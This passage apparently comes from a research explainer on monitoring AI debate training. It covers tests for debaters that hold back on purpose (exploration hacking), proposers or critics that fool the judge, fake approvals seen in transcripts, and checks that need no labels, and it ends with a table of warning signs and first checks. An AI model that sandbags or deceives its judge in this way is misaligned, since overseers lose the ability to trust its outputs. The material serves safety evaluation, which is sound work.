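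One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But Bob might be holding back too, especially if he is a copy of the same model. Another proposal is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much reward the debaters should have been able to find.

If the judge learns too, equilibrium drift means the developer would also have to show that more training on current debates no longer improves the judge. Buhl and colleagues want debate training to continue after deployment, so these tests would have to continue too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for rarely treating them as a tool for managing risks throughout a system's life.

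### Checking without labels

Cross-play and fresh opponents can show without labels whether the debaters have stopped improving at the game. A developer needs labels to compute the judge's MCC, the proposer's accuracy and the blind judge's accuracy. Without labels, the developer can still count how often the judge and the blind judge disagree, which shows how much the debate changes the verdicts but not whether it improves them.

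Transcripts contain some clues, such as the fake approvals and the judge's shrinking replies in DeepMind's runs without a critic. But short replies alone don't prove that anything is wrong, because in the runs with the weakened judge, replies shrank under every set of rules, including debates with a rebuttal, where the judge still dealt with the mathematics.

For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This could work in research, but a developer training its most capable model may have no stronger judge. The method would also miss any trick that fools both judges.

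The remaining option is to test on similar questions whose answers are known. Buhl and colleagues note that how well people judge mathematics may not predict how well they judge subjects where nobody can verify the answer. There, one can check the verdicts for known biases but not for unknown ones. Having experts answer a small sample of new questions would help, but with 100 questions, only a large fall in the judge's MCC would be distinguishable from chance.

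| Sign | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady win rate and flat proposal accuracy | Equilibrium, standstill or circling | Match distant checkpoints against each other |
| Late debater loses to an early opponent | Circling or forgotten tactics | Train a fresh opponent against the latest debater |
| Proposer's reward rises while the judge's MCC falls | Proposer is fooling the judge | Read wrong proposals that the judge accepted |
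| Judge rejects more and more right proposals | Critic is fooling the judge | Compare verdicts with and without the critique |
| Judge's accuracy rises but its lead over the blind judge shrinks | Easier proposals, or a judge that relies less on the debate | Compare both judges on a fixed set of held-out debates |
| Verdicts stay near 50% whatever the debaters write | Judge ignores the arguments | Swap arguments between debates and see whether the verdicts change |
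| Judge does well on old debates but poorly on new ones | Judge has fallen behind the debaters | Train a copy of the judge on new debates |
| Fresh opponent wins easily | Debater is overfitted to its training opponent, or the judge has a weakness | Separate the wins by whether the proposal was right |
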